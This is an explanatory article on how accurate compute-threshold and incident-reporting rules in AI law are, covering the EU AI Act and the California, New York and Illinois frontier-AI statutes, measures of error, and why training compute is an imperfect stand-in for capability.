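# How accurate are bright-line rules for AI compute limits and incident reporting?

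## What a bright-line rule is and which ones AI law uses

A bright-line rule is a legal rule that applies when an easily checked fact is present, with no further judgement. Several recent laws on artificial intelligence rely on such rules. Lawmakers want to know whether a model is dangerous or an incident was serious, but both are hard to determine, so they substitute facts that are easier to check. The most common substitute is the amount of computation a developer used to train a model.

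Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have models that score the same on every test. Alder used 1.01 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train its model, and Birch used 0.99 × 10^26 (10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros). The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, sets its threshold at exactly 10^26. Alder must therefore publish a report when it releases its model and tell the state about certain safety incidents, while Birch has to do neither for its model. The companies are similarly situated, meaning alike in the respect that matters to the rule's purpose, but their legal duties differ because of a 2 percent difference in computing. There appears to be no official figure for how often this happens to real developers.

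A real case partly matches the Alder and Birch example. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek would fall below California's line. Yet testing by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had indicated that they were far easier to hijack, or to prompt past their safeguards, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The match is only partial because that finding concerns weak safeguards more than equal capability.

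### Rules, standards and presumptions

Lawmakers can write a duty as a standard or as a bright-line rule. In traffic law, "drive safely" is a standard. It states the duty in terms of its purpose, and somebody has to judge how it applies to each driver, road and hour. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is a bright-line rule. Its target, the thing it is meant to prevent, is dangerous driving. Speed is the proxy, the easily checked fact that the rule uses in place of the target.

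A speed limit uses speed as a proxy for danger, and the proxy is imperfect. A driver doing 55 on an empty, dry road at dawn breaks the limit but endangers nobody, while a driver doing 45 past a school in thick fog is dangerous but within the limit. But an officer with a radar gun can settle either case in a second, and the drivers could have checked their speed on the dashboard beforehand. If the rule were "drive safely", they might have to wait for a court to tell them whether they had broken it.

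California's legislators evidently had these advantages in mind. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, how complicated that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A speed limit does much better on all three criteria than a term like "dangerous model" would.

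Lawmakers can also use a presumption, which falls between a rule and a standard. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion the law draws from a proxy unless the affected party proves otherwise. A speed law of this kind would treat the driver doing 55 as dangerous unless she proved otherwise, for example with evidence that the road was empty. Under a conclusive presumption, a court would draw the same conclusion and refuse to hear her evidence. In practice, a conclusive presumption works much like a bright-line rule, except that lawmakers explicitly state its target, here dangerous driving. In an individualised assessment, the decision-maker uses no proxy and judges the facts of the particular driver, AI model, company or incident.

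### What the number counts

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as a multiplication. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train it by running data through it and adjusting the parameters a little at a time. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s refers to a computer's speed in operations per second.

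A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text, a token being a word or part of a word. A model with one billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would then take about 10^23 operations. A model with a trillion parameters and the same text would take about 10^26. For a sense of scale, a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, and 20,000 such chips at full speed would need about two months. (These figures are illustrations and describe no particular model.)

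Training compute appeals to regulators because it captures both the size of the model and the amount of data in one number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as a reason for relying on it, and add that providers can estimate it without great difficulty. In the same paragraph, the Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

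### Three jobs for a line

A bright line can determine who a rule covers. For example, many countries require a special licence to drive a vehicle above a certain weight, though the vehicle's weight doesn't measure how well anyone drives.

A bright-line rule can also trigger closer scrutiny. If a driver's roadside breath test is over the limit, police may take the driver to a station for a more accurate test. The roadside test only has to be accurate enough to justify the second one.

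Finally, a line can prove that a duty was kept. A radar reading of 48 proves that a driver obeyed a limit of 50, but if the law also requires him to drive safely, the reading is at best one piece of evidence that he did. So a line can prove compliance only with a duty written in terms of that line, unless lawmakers also provide that staying on the right side of it counts as compliance with a broader duty. Most of the confusion about "verifying" AI rules comes from overlooking this distinction, because the lines now in AI law mainly determine what the law covers and trigger scrutiny.

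### The lines in current law

The main examples are the European Union's AI Act and the laws of three American states. California was the first of the three, followed by New York, with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set with shared scope and definitions. Their definitions of a frontier model and of a large frontier developer do match almost word for word.

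| Law | Line | Effect of crossing it | Can evidence about the model change the result? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose AI model | Yes, in both directions | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "high-impact capabilities", and so of systemic risk | Yes; the Commission can also designate models below the line | Since 2 August 2025 |
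| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer is a frontier developer | No | In force; signed 29 September 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | The compute line, plus revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Developer is a large frontier developer, with heavier duties | No | As above |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same compute and revenue lines | Same two classes; exempts academic research at accredited New York universities | No | From 1 January 2027 |
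| Illinois, SB 315 | Same compute and revenue lines | Same two classes | No | From 1 January 2027; safety-framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

The New York date comes from a law firm's alert, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which also reports that the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law was signed on 6 July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's staggered start.

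The European line at 10^23 is the least binding in the table. It comes from Commission guidelines, which do not bind providers, and does not appear in the AI Act. The Act uses a standard instead, defining a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission reasoned that many companies would have to decide for themselves whether their models met this standard and needed something simple to check, so it offered the compute figure as an indication. It still expects to look at individual cases.

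The Commission's own examples include exceptions to this indication. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is over the line and generates text, but the Commission would not count it as general-purpose because it does one narrow thing. A model below the line would count if, exceptionally, it was good at a wide range of tasks. The Commission also changed the figure after a public consultation. Several models on its earlier list of examples had used less than 10^23 FLOP, and it decided that these were research models from universities and non-profits, unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The line therefore reflects a choice about whom to regulate as well as a technical estimate of what models can do.

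At 10^25 FLOP the Act creates a rebuttable presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest with evidence about its model. Providers of models with systemic risk have much heavier duties. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. If their models are open-source, they also lose an exemption from some transparency duties.

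The Act uses the 10^25 threshold as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission accepts that this level will rise over time, but the threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it. As developers use more compute for training, models that are no longer among the most advanced will keep crossing it. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission says it may amend the threshold without going back through the full legislative procedure.

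The American states define which developers are covered by a training threshold of 10^26 operations, with no exception for harmless models above it or dangerous models below it. California's legislators acknowledged the risk from models below the threshold in the statute's findings. They wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, in which case more legislation might be necessary.

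*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, used "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models and gave DeepSeek's R1 as a noteworthy example. SB 53 instead defines the term by a proxy for capability, the number of computing operations used in training. The report called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised policymakers to keep the ability to replace a metric as well as adjust its value. California's yearly review can only produce recommendations, which the legislature would have to act on.

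Even a plain rule takes some judgement to apply. The 10^26 threshold applies only to a "foundation model", meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so someone has to decide what counts as broad. The compute count also includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" that a developer makes to an earlier model, and "material" is a standard that someone has to interpret.

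The American compute threshold is ten times the European one. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but does not count as a frontier model in California. The difference is not necessarily a mistake, since the laws impose different duties and developers can challenge the EU presumption, but the two thresholds cannot both mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

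In the state laws, the compute threshold mostly determines which developers are covered, and the revenue threshold determines which of them face closer scrutiny, sparing companies with fewer resources. In California, a frontier developer of any size must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only a large one must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries about its internal use of models. In all three states, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to publish required information or report an incident. New York at first planned an additional threshold of $100 million in computing costs for training, but the final version follows California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After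 Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The 10^26 figure predates all of these statutes. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used it to decide which models developers had to report to the federal government, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. The order has since been rescinded, but state laws still use the figure.

### Proving that a duty was kept

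The bright lines establish that Alder is a large frontier developer, but they cannot show whether it then did what it should.

Some of Alder's duties are easy to check. An official can find out in a few minutes whether the company has a framework on its website, and whether it published a changed version within 30 days of a material modification. Alder must also describe in the framework how it reviews the "adequacy" of its safeguards before deploying a model, and then comply with the framework. Those duties are harder to check, and a count of operations could not prove that Alder had complied.

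SB 53 contains two provisions under which a developer "shall be deemed in compliance", and they are the closest the statute comes to a line that proves compliance. Under the first, a developer satisfies the duty to publish a transparency report by including the required information about a model in a larger document, such as a system card (a technical summary). This provision covers where the information may appear, and a separate prohibition on misleading statements covers its accuracy. Under the second, a developer can meet the incident-reporting section by following a federal scheme that the state has designated as equivalent. The developer is protected only to the extent that it actually meets the federal requirements, so someone still has to check whether it does.

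Illinois has gone further toward verification. Large frontier developers there will have to hire an independent auditor every year, which Morrison Foerster notes neither California nor New York requires. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls, tasks that call for the judgement of a professional who has read the company's documents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes California's approach as one in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. It also lists which companies to cover among the choices California makes in implementing the law, so the coverage line may not be settled.

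Outsiders may also be unable to check directly that a company is below the line. In Europe, a provider that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, give its estimate, and explain how it reached it. SB 53 does not require developers to publish their compute figures, and Birch, at 0.99 × 10^26, does not have to file anything. Unless Birch volunteers the number, an outsider would have to infer it.

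None of the four laws caps training compute; they let developers train models as large as they like and attach obligations to the result. Compliance with a cap would be simpler to prove. If a treaty forbade any training run above 10^26 operations, a reliable count of 0.99 × 10^26 would prove that Birch had complied, without anyone having to assess how capable its model was. The proof would still depend on an honest count, and a company could comply fully while building something dangerous.

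Incident reporting has no equivalent shortcut. A dated report can show that a company met the deadline for an incident it disclosed. But if a company files nothing, the regulator cannot tell whether it had no incidents, missed them, or decided that they did not meet the legal definition.

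## How to measure the errors of a line

Measuring a rule's errors requires comparing the cases it caught with the cases it should have caught. Catching a harmless model is a false positive, or false alarm, and missing a dangerous one is a false negative.

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the rule catches, and precision is the share of caught models that are dangerous. People who fear that a dangerous model will go unnoticed care mostly about sensitivity, while a company with a harmless model and a large compliance bill cares about precision.

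### An example with 100 models

Suppose there are 100 AI models, and we know which 20 are dangerous and which 80 are harmless. Legislators are choosing between two compute lines, one ten times as high as the other. All the numbers here are invented.

| | High line | Line ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Harmless models caught, of 80 | 2 | 22 |
| Sensitivity | 8 of 20, or 40% | 18 of 20, or 90% |
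| Precision | 8 of 10, or 80% | 18 of 40, or 45% |
| Misses plus false alarms | 12 + 2 = 14 | 2 + 22 = 24 |

Lowering a line cannot reduce its sensitivity, because the lower line covers everything the higher one did. Its precision will usually fall, because models trained with less compute are presumably less likely to be dangerous.

Total errors can be a misleading way to compare lines. A law that caught nothing would make only 20 errors, all of them misses, which is fewer than the lower line's 24. The percentage of models sorted correctly can also make a line look better than it is. If the legislators added 900 tiny, harmless models to their list, the high line would sort 98.6 percent of the 1,000 models correctly, up from 86 percent of the original 100, but it would still miss 12 of the 20 dangerous ones.

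Precision has a weakness too, because it depends on how common dangerous models are. If there were 800 harmless models instead of 80, and the lower line caught the same share of them, it would catch 220. Its precision would drop from 45 percent to about 8 percent, even though it would still tell dangerous models from harmless ones just as well. A regulator therefore could not assume that a line's precision would stay the same from year to year.

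### When a lower line is worth having

The lower line catches 10 more dangerous models but raises 20 more false alarms. Let *m* be the harm from a miss and *f* the harm from a false alarm. The total harm is 12*m* + 2*f* with the high line and 2*m* + 22*f* with the lower one. The lower line is therefore less harmful when 10*m* is greater than 20*f*, which means a miss is more than twice as harmful as a false alarm.

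The same reasoning works for any change to a line. If a share *p* of the newly caught models are dangerous, lowering the line is worthwhile when *m*/*f* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. For the move from the high line to the lower one, *p* is one third, so *m*/*f* must be greater than two. The high line is better than no law if a miss is more than a quarter as bad as a false alarm. Covering all 100 models would be better than the lower line only if a miss were more than 29 times as bad as a false alarm, because it would catch just two more dangerous models and add 58 false alarms.

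Estimating *m* and *f* is the hard part. For a miss, the relevant harm is what the legal duty would have prevented, which may be much less than all the harm the model does. A duty to publish a model's release date places little burden on a company caught by a false alarm, but it may not prevent much harm either. An annual audit might prevent more, but it would cost every harmless company that had to have one more money. The right place for a line therefore depends on the duty attached to it, and a line that triggers several duties may be too low for one and too high for another.

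Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply the two kinds of error to audits of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They describe a false positive as an audit that is too burdensome for the real risk, and a false negative as a system or company that gets less scrutiny than its danger calls for. They warn that small startups that can't afford even a basic audit might give up on launching a product, and they note that different groups will tolerate the two errors differently. Their definitions also allow for degrees of error. If an auditor examines a dangerous company too lightly, that is a false negative under their definition, but a table of caught and missed models would record it as a success.

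### The target decides what counts as an error

In the example, we knew which 20 models were dangerous. Real legislators have to define "dangerous" before anyone can count a line's errors, and the count depends on the definition.

Suppose that the 20 dangerous models are the ones capable of helping with a serious cyberattack. Six of them are open only to a few vetted researchers, behind strong safeguards, so their expected harm is small. The high line catches four of those six. Four less capable models, all below the line, have weak safeguards and millions of users, so their expected harm is large. If the target is expected harm, there are 18 dangerous models (20 − 6 + 4), and the high line catches four of them. This change of target alone lowers the line's sensitivity from 40 to 22 percent and its precision from 80 to 40 percent.

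A third possible target is whether a model needs scrutiny. A doctor can be right to order a scan that finds nothing, if the symptoms justified it. Likewise, if every model above the high line needed scrutiny, all 10 catches would be correct, for a precision of 100 percent. This is the most forgiving target for a compute line, and it fits the advice of Bommasani and colleagues that compute thresholds may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply.

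If legislators say that a model needs scrutiny *because* it used a lot of compute, their compute line cannot produce a false positive, which can make the rule impossible to criticise. To measure the line's errors, they would need a separate account of when scrutiny is worthwhile, for example when a closer look has a reasonable chance of changing what the developer or the regulator does.

The EU's line is meant to catch models with high-impact capabilities, while California's is meant to catch models that pose catastrophic risk. Flagging a very capable, very well guarded model could therefore be correct under the EU's target but a false alarm under California's.

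Even legislators who agree that a line should track capability must decide which capabilities count. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. This definition is closer to capability than a count of operations is. But they acknowledge that a specialised system trained on certain kinds of data might do badly on general tests and still be dangerous in one area. They suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could catch some of these systems.

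Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold to suit the law's purpose. A law meant to spare startups could use headcount or revenue, one meant to prevent misuse could use the results of tests for the relevant capabilities, and one meant to address large-scale disruption could use how widely people use a model. But a legislature often has several of these purposes at once, and a line that serves one of them well will produce errors when judged by another.

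### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive laws

Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek addressed this problem in *The Equal Protection of the Laws* (1949). They asked how a law can single out some people for special treatment when the US Constitution promises everyone equal protection. They answered that a reasonable classification includes everyone who is similarly situated with respect to the law's purpose.

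To test a law, they compared the people who have the trait it picks out with the people who are part of the "mischief" it is meant to cure. The trait corresponds to the proxy, and the mischief to the target. The two groups can be related in five ways:

- They are identical, which is the ideal.
- They don't overlap at all, so the law is useless.
- Everyone with the trait is part of the mischief, but so are some people without it. The law is under-inclusive, and its errors are false negatives.
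- Everyone who is part of the mischief has the trait, but so do some innocent people. The law is over-inclusive, and its errors are false positives. Tussman and tenBroek's example was King Herod, who ordered the killing of all the boys born on a particular day because one of them would bring about his downfall.
- The groups partly overlap, so the law is over-inclusive and under-inclusive at once.

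Both lines in the 100-model example belong to the last type. The high line is mainly under-inclusive, with 12 misses and 2 false alarms, and the lower line is mainly over-inclusive. The classification shows which kinds of error a law makes, and sensitivity and precision measure how common each kind is.

Tussman and tenBroek thought over-inclusive laws were harder to defend because they burden bystanders, whereas everyone caught by an under-inclusive law is at least part of the problem. Comparing the total harm from each kind of error can instead favor an over-inclusive law. If a false alarm means some paperwork for a bystander and a missed model could help someone cause a disaster, a legislature may reasonably accept many false alarms. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Tussman and tenBroek were asking what the state owes to the people it regulates, while the comparison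 counts harm to everyone.

The California Supreme Court takes a similar approach. In a passage of *Briggs v. Brown* (2017) reproduced by Alexi, a legal research service, the court asks whether people are "similarly situated" for the purposes of the challenged law, rather than for all purposes. Alder and Birch have equal test scores, so they are alike if the purpose is to control what models can do. If the purpose is to spare companies with little money, their revenues matter instead of their scores.

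The principle of treating like cases alike applies only after someone has decided which cases are alike, and some theorists have called it empty for that reason. But it still limits what officials can do after that decision. If an official has found that Alder and Birch pose the same risk, a 2 percent difference in compute does not by itself justify treating them differently.

The official could reply that the law is also meant to be cheap and predictable to apply. That is a fair point, and the best defence of bright lines in general. But it would justify almost any line, however badly placed, so it cannot be the only standard for judging the law.

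### Bad proxies and bad readings

The driver doing 55 on an empty road is an example of proxy error, because officials have his speed right but it is a poor guide to the target. If a faulty radar gun shows 55 when he is doing 48, officials have his speed wrong, which is a measurement error.

Some lines have hardly any proxy error. Bommasani and colleagues mention a US limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. Lead itself is the poison, so measuring it correctly comes close to measuring the danger. Training compute is much less directly connected to the harm that AI laws are meant to prevent, and even a perfect count of operations would not reduce its proxy error.

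Proxy errors and measurement errors can also cancel out. Suppose a developer used 1.04 × 10^26 operations but mistakenly reports 0.98 × 10^26, just under California's line. The mistake wrongly exempts the model if it is dangerous, but prevents a false alarm if it is harmless. In the harmless case, an auditor who corrected the count would add an error to the total. A regulator therefore cannot calculate the total error rate by simply adding the proxy and measurement error rates. This does not justify careless counting, which would exempt dangerous models as readily as harmless ones.

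Measurement errors change the outcome only for models fairly close to the line. If the line is 10^26 operations and reports can be wrong by up to 10 percent either way, only models that actually used between about 0.91 and 1.11 × 10^26 operations can end up on the wrong side. If 100 models were spread between 10^23 and 10^27 operations, with equal numbers in each tenfold range, about two would fall in that band. If reports could be wrong by a factor of two, the band would be wider and include about 15. These figures are invented, and the share would be higher if developers aimed to finish just below the line.

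Proxy errors can occur at any distance from the line. A harmless model trained with 10^27 operations is a false positive no matter how carefully its developer counted them. Some real models fall on the wrong side of a line, which shows that a large difference in compute doesn't guarantee a large difference in capability.

Changing the proxy often trades one kind of error for the other. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, observes that training compute can be measured reliably but may be a poor proxy for risk, while data on how people use a released model may reflect risk well but be hard to obtain. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test the model only after finishing it and learn its effects only after releasing it. A law that relied on those effects could not easily require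 precautions during training.

### Two similar companies on either side

Bommasani and colleagues make the more basic criticism that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides cases into two groups. Suppose compute were a perfect proxy for risk, so that each extra operation made a model very slightly more dangerous. The line would still separate Alder's model from Birch's, even though Alder's would be only slightly more dangerous.

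If the proxy is good, this kind of unequal treatment occurs mostly near the line. Two models at 3.01 and 2.99 × 10^26 are also very similar, but the law covers both. The law can treat companies with similar compute differently only if the line falls between them, and moving the line transfers the problem to another pair. If the proxy is poor, equally dangerous models may have used very different amounts of compute, and a rule can treat them differently even when both are far from the line.

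A rule can be accurate on average and still treat two similar developers unfairly. Suppose a legislature defines a model as dangerous if its risk is above a certain level, and Alder's model is barely above that level while Birch's is barely below. If the compute line sorts both correctly, the error count is zero, but Alder can still fairly complain that its rival has almost the same risk and none of the extra duties. The seriousness of that complaint depends on how much the duties increase at the line, which sensitivity and precision do not measure.

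A rough measure of unequal treatment is the number of pairs, within the dangerous or harmless group, in which the line catches one model and misses the other. The 20 dangerous models form 190 pairs. The high line splits 96 of them (8 × 12), or about half, and the lower line splits 36, or 19 percent. The 80 harmless models form 3,160 pairs. The high line splits 156 of them, or 5 percent, and the lower line splits 1,276, or 40 percent. The lower line therefore treats dangerous models more equally but harmless ones much less equally.

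A law that covered all 100 models, or none of them, would separate no pairs. Equal treatment is easy to achieve if the law doesn't have to accomplish anything else, so a count of separated pairs is useful only alongside the other measures.

Companies have some protection against unfairness at the line, because they know when they are approaching it and can prepare for the duties before they cross. That weakens Alder's complaint, but it also means Birch may have stopped at 0.99 × 10^26 on purpose.

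### Whether anyone can know the error rate

The arithmetic so far depends on knowing which models are dangerous. A sceptic could object that nobody knows this, so nobody can state an error rate for an AI rule. Police can check a roadside breath test against a blood sample, but no equivalent test exists for whether a model is dangerous. A dangerous model may have caused no harm yet, through luck or because the wrong person hasn't used it. Capability tests are also proxies, and experts disagree about which ones to trust.

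Bommasani finds no scientific consensus on compute thresholds, which gives this objection some support. Some researchers favour thresholds if lawmakers design them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside measures closer to the risk. An accepted error rate would presumably have settled much of this disagreement.

The objection rules out only an exact rate, and finding capable models below the line is one way to put limits on the rate. Suppose a line catches 10 models, and testers then show that 5 models below it have the capability the law targets. Even if all 10 caught models have it too, the line has caught only 10 of at least 15 capable models, so its sensitivity cannot exceed 67 percent. In general, if a line catches *C* models and testers confirm *k* misses, sensitivity is at most *C*/(*C* + *k*). In the 100-model example, testers who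 found all 12 of the high line's misses could lower the limit to 45 percent, not far from the true figure of 40 percent.

With this method, it is easier to prove that a line missed a capable model than to prove that it caught a harmless one. A model that completes a dangerous task in a fair test has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right instructions.

It also gives only an upper limit on sensitivity, because testers tend to choose models that already look interesting, and the rest may include capable ones too. Random sampling would let testers estimate the total. If they sampled 30 of the 90 models below the high line and found 4 capable ones, their best estimate would be 12 among all 90. Finding none would be encouraging but not conclusive, because if 7 of the 90 were capable, a random sample of 30 would still miss all 7 about one time in 20. The testers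 would need access to models whose developers have no duty to provide it.

Later incidents are another source of evidence, and the more useful one if the target is actual harm. An incident traced to a model below the line suggests that the line missed something. Bommasani and colleagues argue that incident reporting can also reveal kinds of harm that regulators had not thought to look for. But a widely used model will produce more incidents than an equally dangerous model with few users, and past incidents are little help with a catastrophe that has never happened. Companies also may not report everything. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting elsewhere, such as the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

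Errors are also harder to measure when one line decides both who is covered and who must report. California's mandatory reports will contain incidents from companies above the line, such as Alder, and few or none from companies below it, where all the misses are. An official who relied on those reports might conclude that the line had missed nothing.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. This would help fill this gap if the public could report on any model. News coverage could also help. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses a machine-learning model to collect press reports of incidents worldwide, regardless of the size of the training run involved.

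## Training compute as a stand-in for capability and risk

The example with 100 models assumed that a model trained with more compute is more likely to be dangerous. Lawmakers in Europe and America made the same assumption when they chose their lines. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends it in detail.

Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and that a more capable model can do more damage. Developers can calculate compute cheaply, estimate it before training starts and let outsiders check it. Cutting compute to escape a law would usually make the model worse, which discourages evasion. Compute also tracks spending, so a compute threshold mainly affects companies that can afford the paperwork. Heim and Koessler conclude that no other available measure is as good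 at picking out models that deserve a closer look, but they don't think compute should decide which safeguards a model needs.

### From compute to capability

Language models learn mostly by predicting text. In pretraining, the first stage, a developer shows the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts it to predict each next token. The usual measure of how well it does this is called loss:

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

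Here *n* is the number of tokens in a test text, *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token before seeing it, *p*₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 40 percent has a loss of about 0.92, and better predictions lower the loss. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, in patterns they call scaling laws. Heim and Koessler's first premise depends on these laws.

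Loss predicts useful ability less reliably than compute predicts loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported the losses of the company's models on a set of internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and a much later model, at about 0.76, began to produce important results in mathematics. Ability rose as loss fell, but Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Without that knowledge, a legislature could not work out where to set a compute limit, even with a perfect scaling law.

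Training that comes after pretraining weakens the link further. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, examined the problem in an article written jointly with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Its main example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 is probably GPT-4o with reasoning training added. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77. On the hardest level of a mathematics test the scores were 50 and 95 percent. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI had spent on pretraining GPT-4o, and that the same compute spent on more pretraining would have changed the scores very little. (Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered, which is not training compute at all.)

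Suppose Birch pretrains a model with 0.90 × 10^26 operations and uses another 0.09 × 10^26 on reasoning training. The total is 0.99 × 10^26, which is still under California's line. Alder pretrains a model with 1.01 × 10^26 operations and does no further training. Birch's model may be far better than Alder's, even though only Alder's is over the line.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a comparison on 4 December 2026 that supports the same point with more models. He compared the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reported his figures.

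| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that covered every model with a loss below 0.89 would cover GPT-4.5 but not o1 or o3, which are more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan chose this small set of models to argue against a proposal of Pachocki's, and they come from a period when OpenAI made most of its progress outside pretraining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Loss may therefore track capability better for the newest models than for those in the table. Loss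 also differs from compute, because a developer can lower it with better data or methods as well as with more operations. Still, if pretraining loss can stay flat while capability climbs by 22 points, a count of pretraining operations is unlikely to track capability any better.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could match an unimproved one trained with 10^26. They still advise regulators to count pretraining compute alone, because scaling laws describe pretraining and fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as much compute. In the largest ordinary case they knew of, it took 14 percent.

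That advice is now out of date. According to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at a tenth of the pretraining total would overtake pretraining in roughly four to seven months, though nobody could sustain them for long. California's legislators didn't follow the advice. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, the main method for reasoning), which keeps the count closer to what developers actually do. But it gives every operation the same weight, and an operation spent on reasoning may add much more capability than one spent on pretraining.

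### Compute that no one counts

Some of the compute behind a model goes into training or running other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the internal outputs of a large "teacher". An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and used about 3 percent as much training compute. Epoch AI notes that Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with help from a larger one, Behemoth, and that policies typically count only the student's training run.

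Companies have a strong financial reason to do this. In 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large Claude 3.0 Opus and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. If a company can move most of a big model's ability into a cheaper one, it may have little reason to sell the big one. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had done something similar with Claude 3.5 Opus, keeping the finished model unreleased and using it to generate training data for Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers.

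Generated training text, known as synthetic data, can take a lot of compute to produce. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, it came to about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. Reward models, which are separate models that grade the answers of the model in training, also use compute. OpenAI's researchers partly credited them for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Unlike President Biden's order, the EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data towards a model's total. Epoch AI says current rules leave out reward models entirely.

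How much distillation matters under SB 53 depends on who owns the larger model. Suppose Alder trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and distils it into a student that needs 6 × 10^24. The teacher makes Alder a frontier developer, so the law still covers the company. The student is probably not a frontier model, so Alder could release it without the report that a frontier model requires. (A lawyer might argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the teacher, which would make the student a frontier model too.) If Birch instead trains its model on text that Alder's teacher generated, Birch has no duties under the law because it has trained nothing above the threshold, although its model may be just as good as Alder's student.

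Regulators also can't tell from training compute what happens to a model after training. Giving a model tools, for example, can make it much more capable without adding to its training compute. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, gives a Claude model access to outside tools and databases, and is far more capable than the model alone. OpenAI's o3 also does much better on tests when it can use tools.

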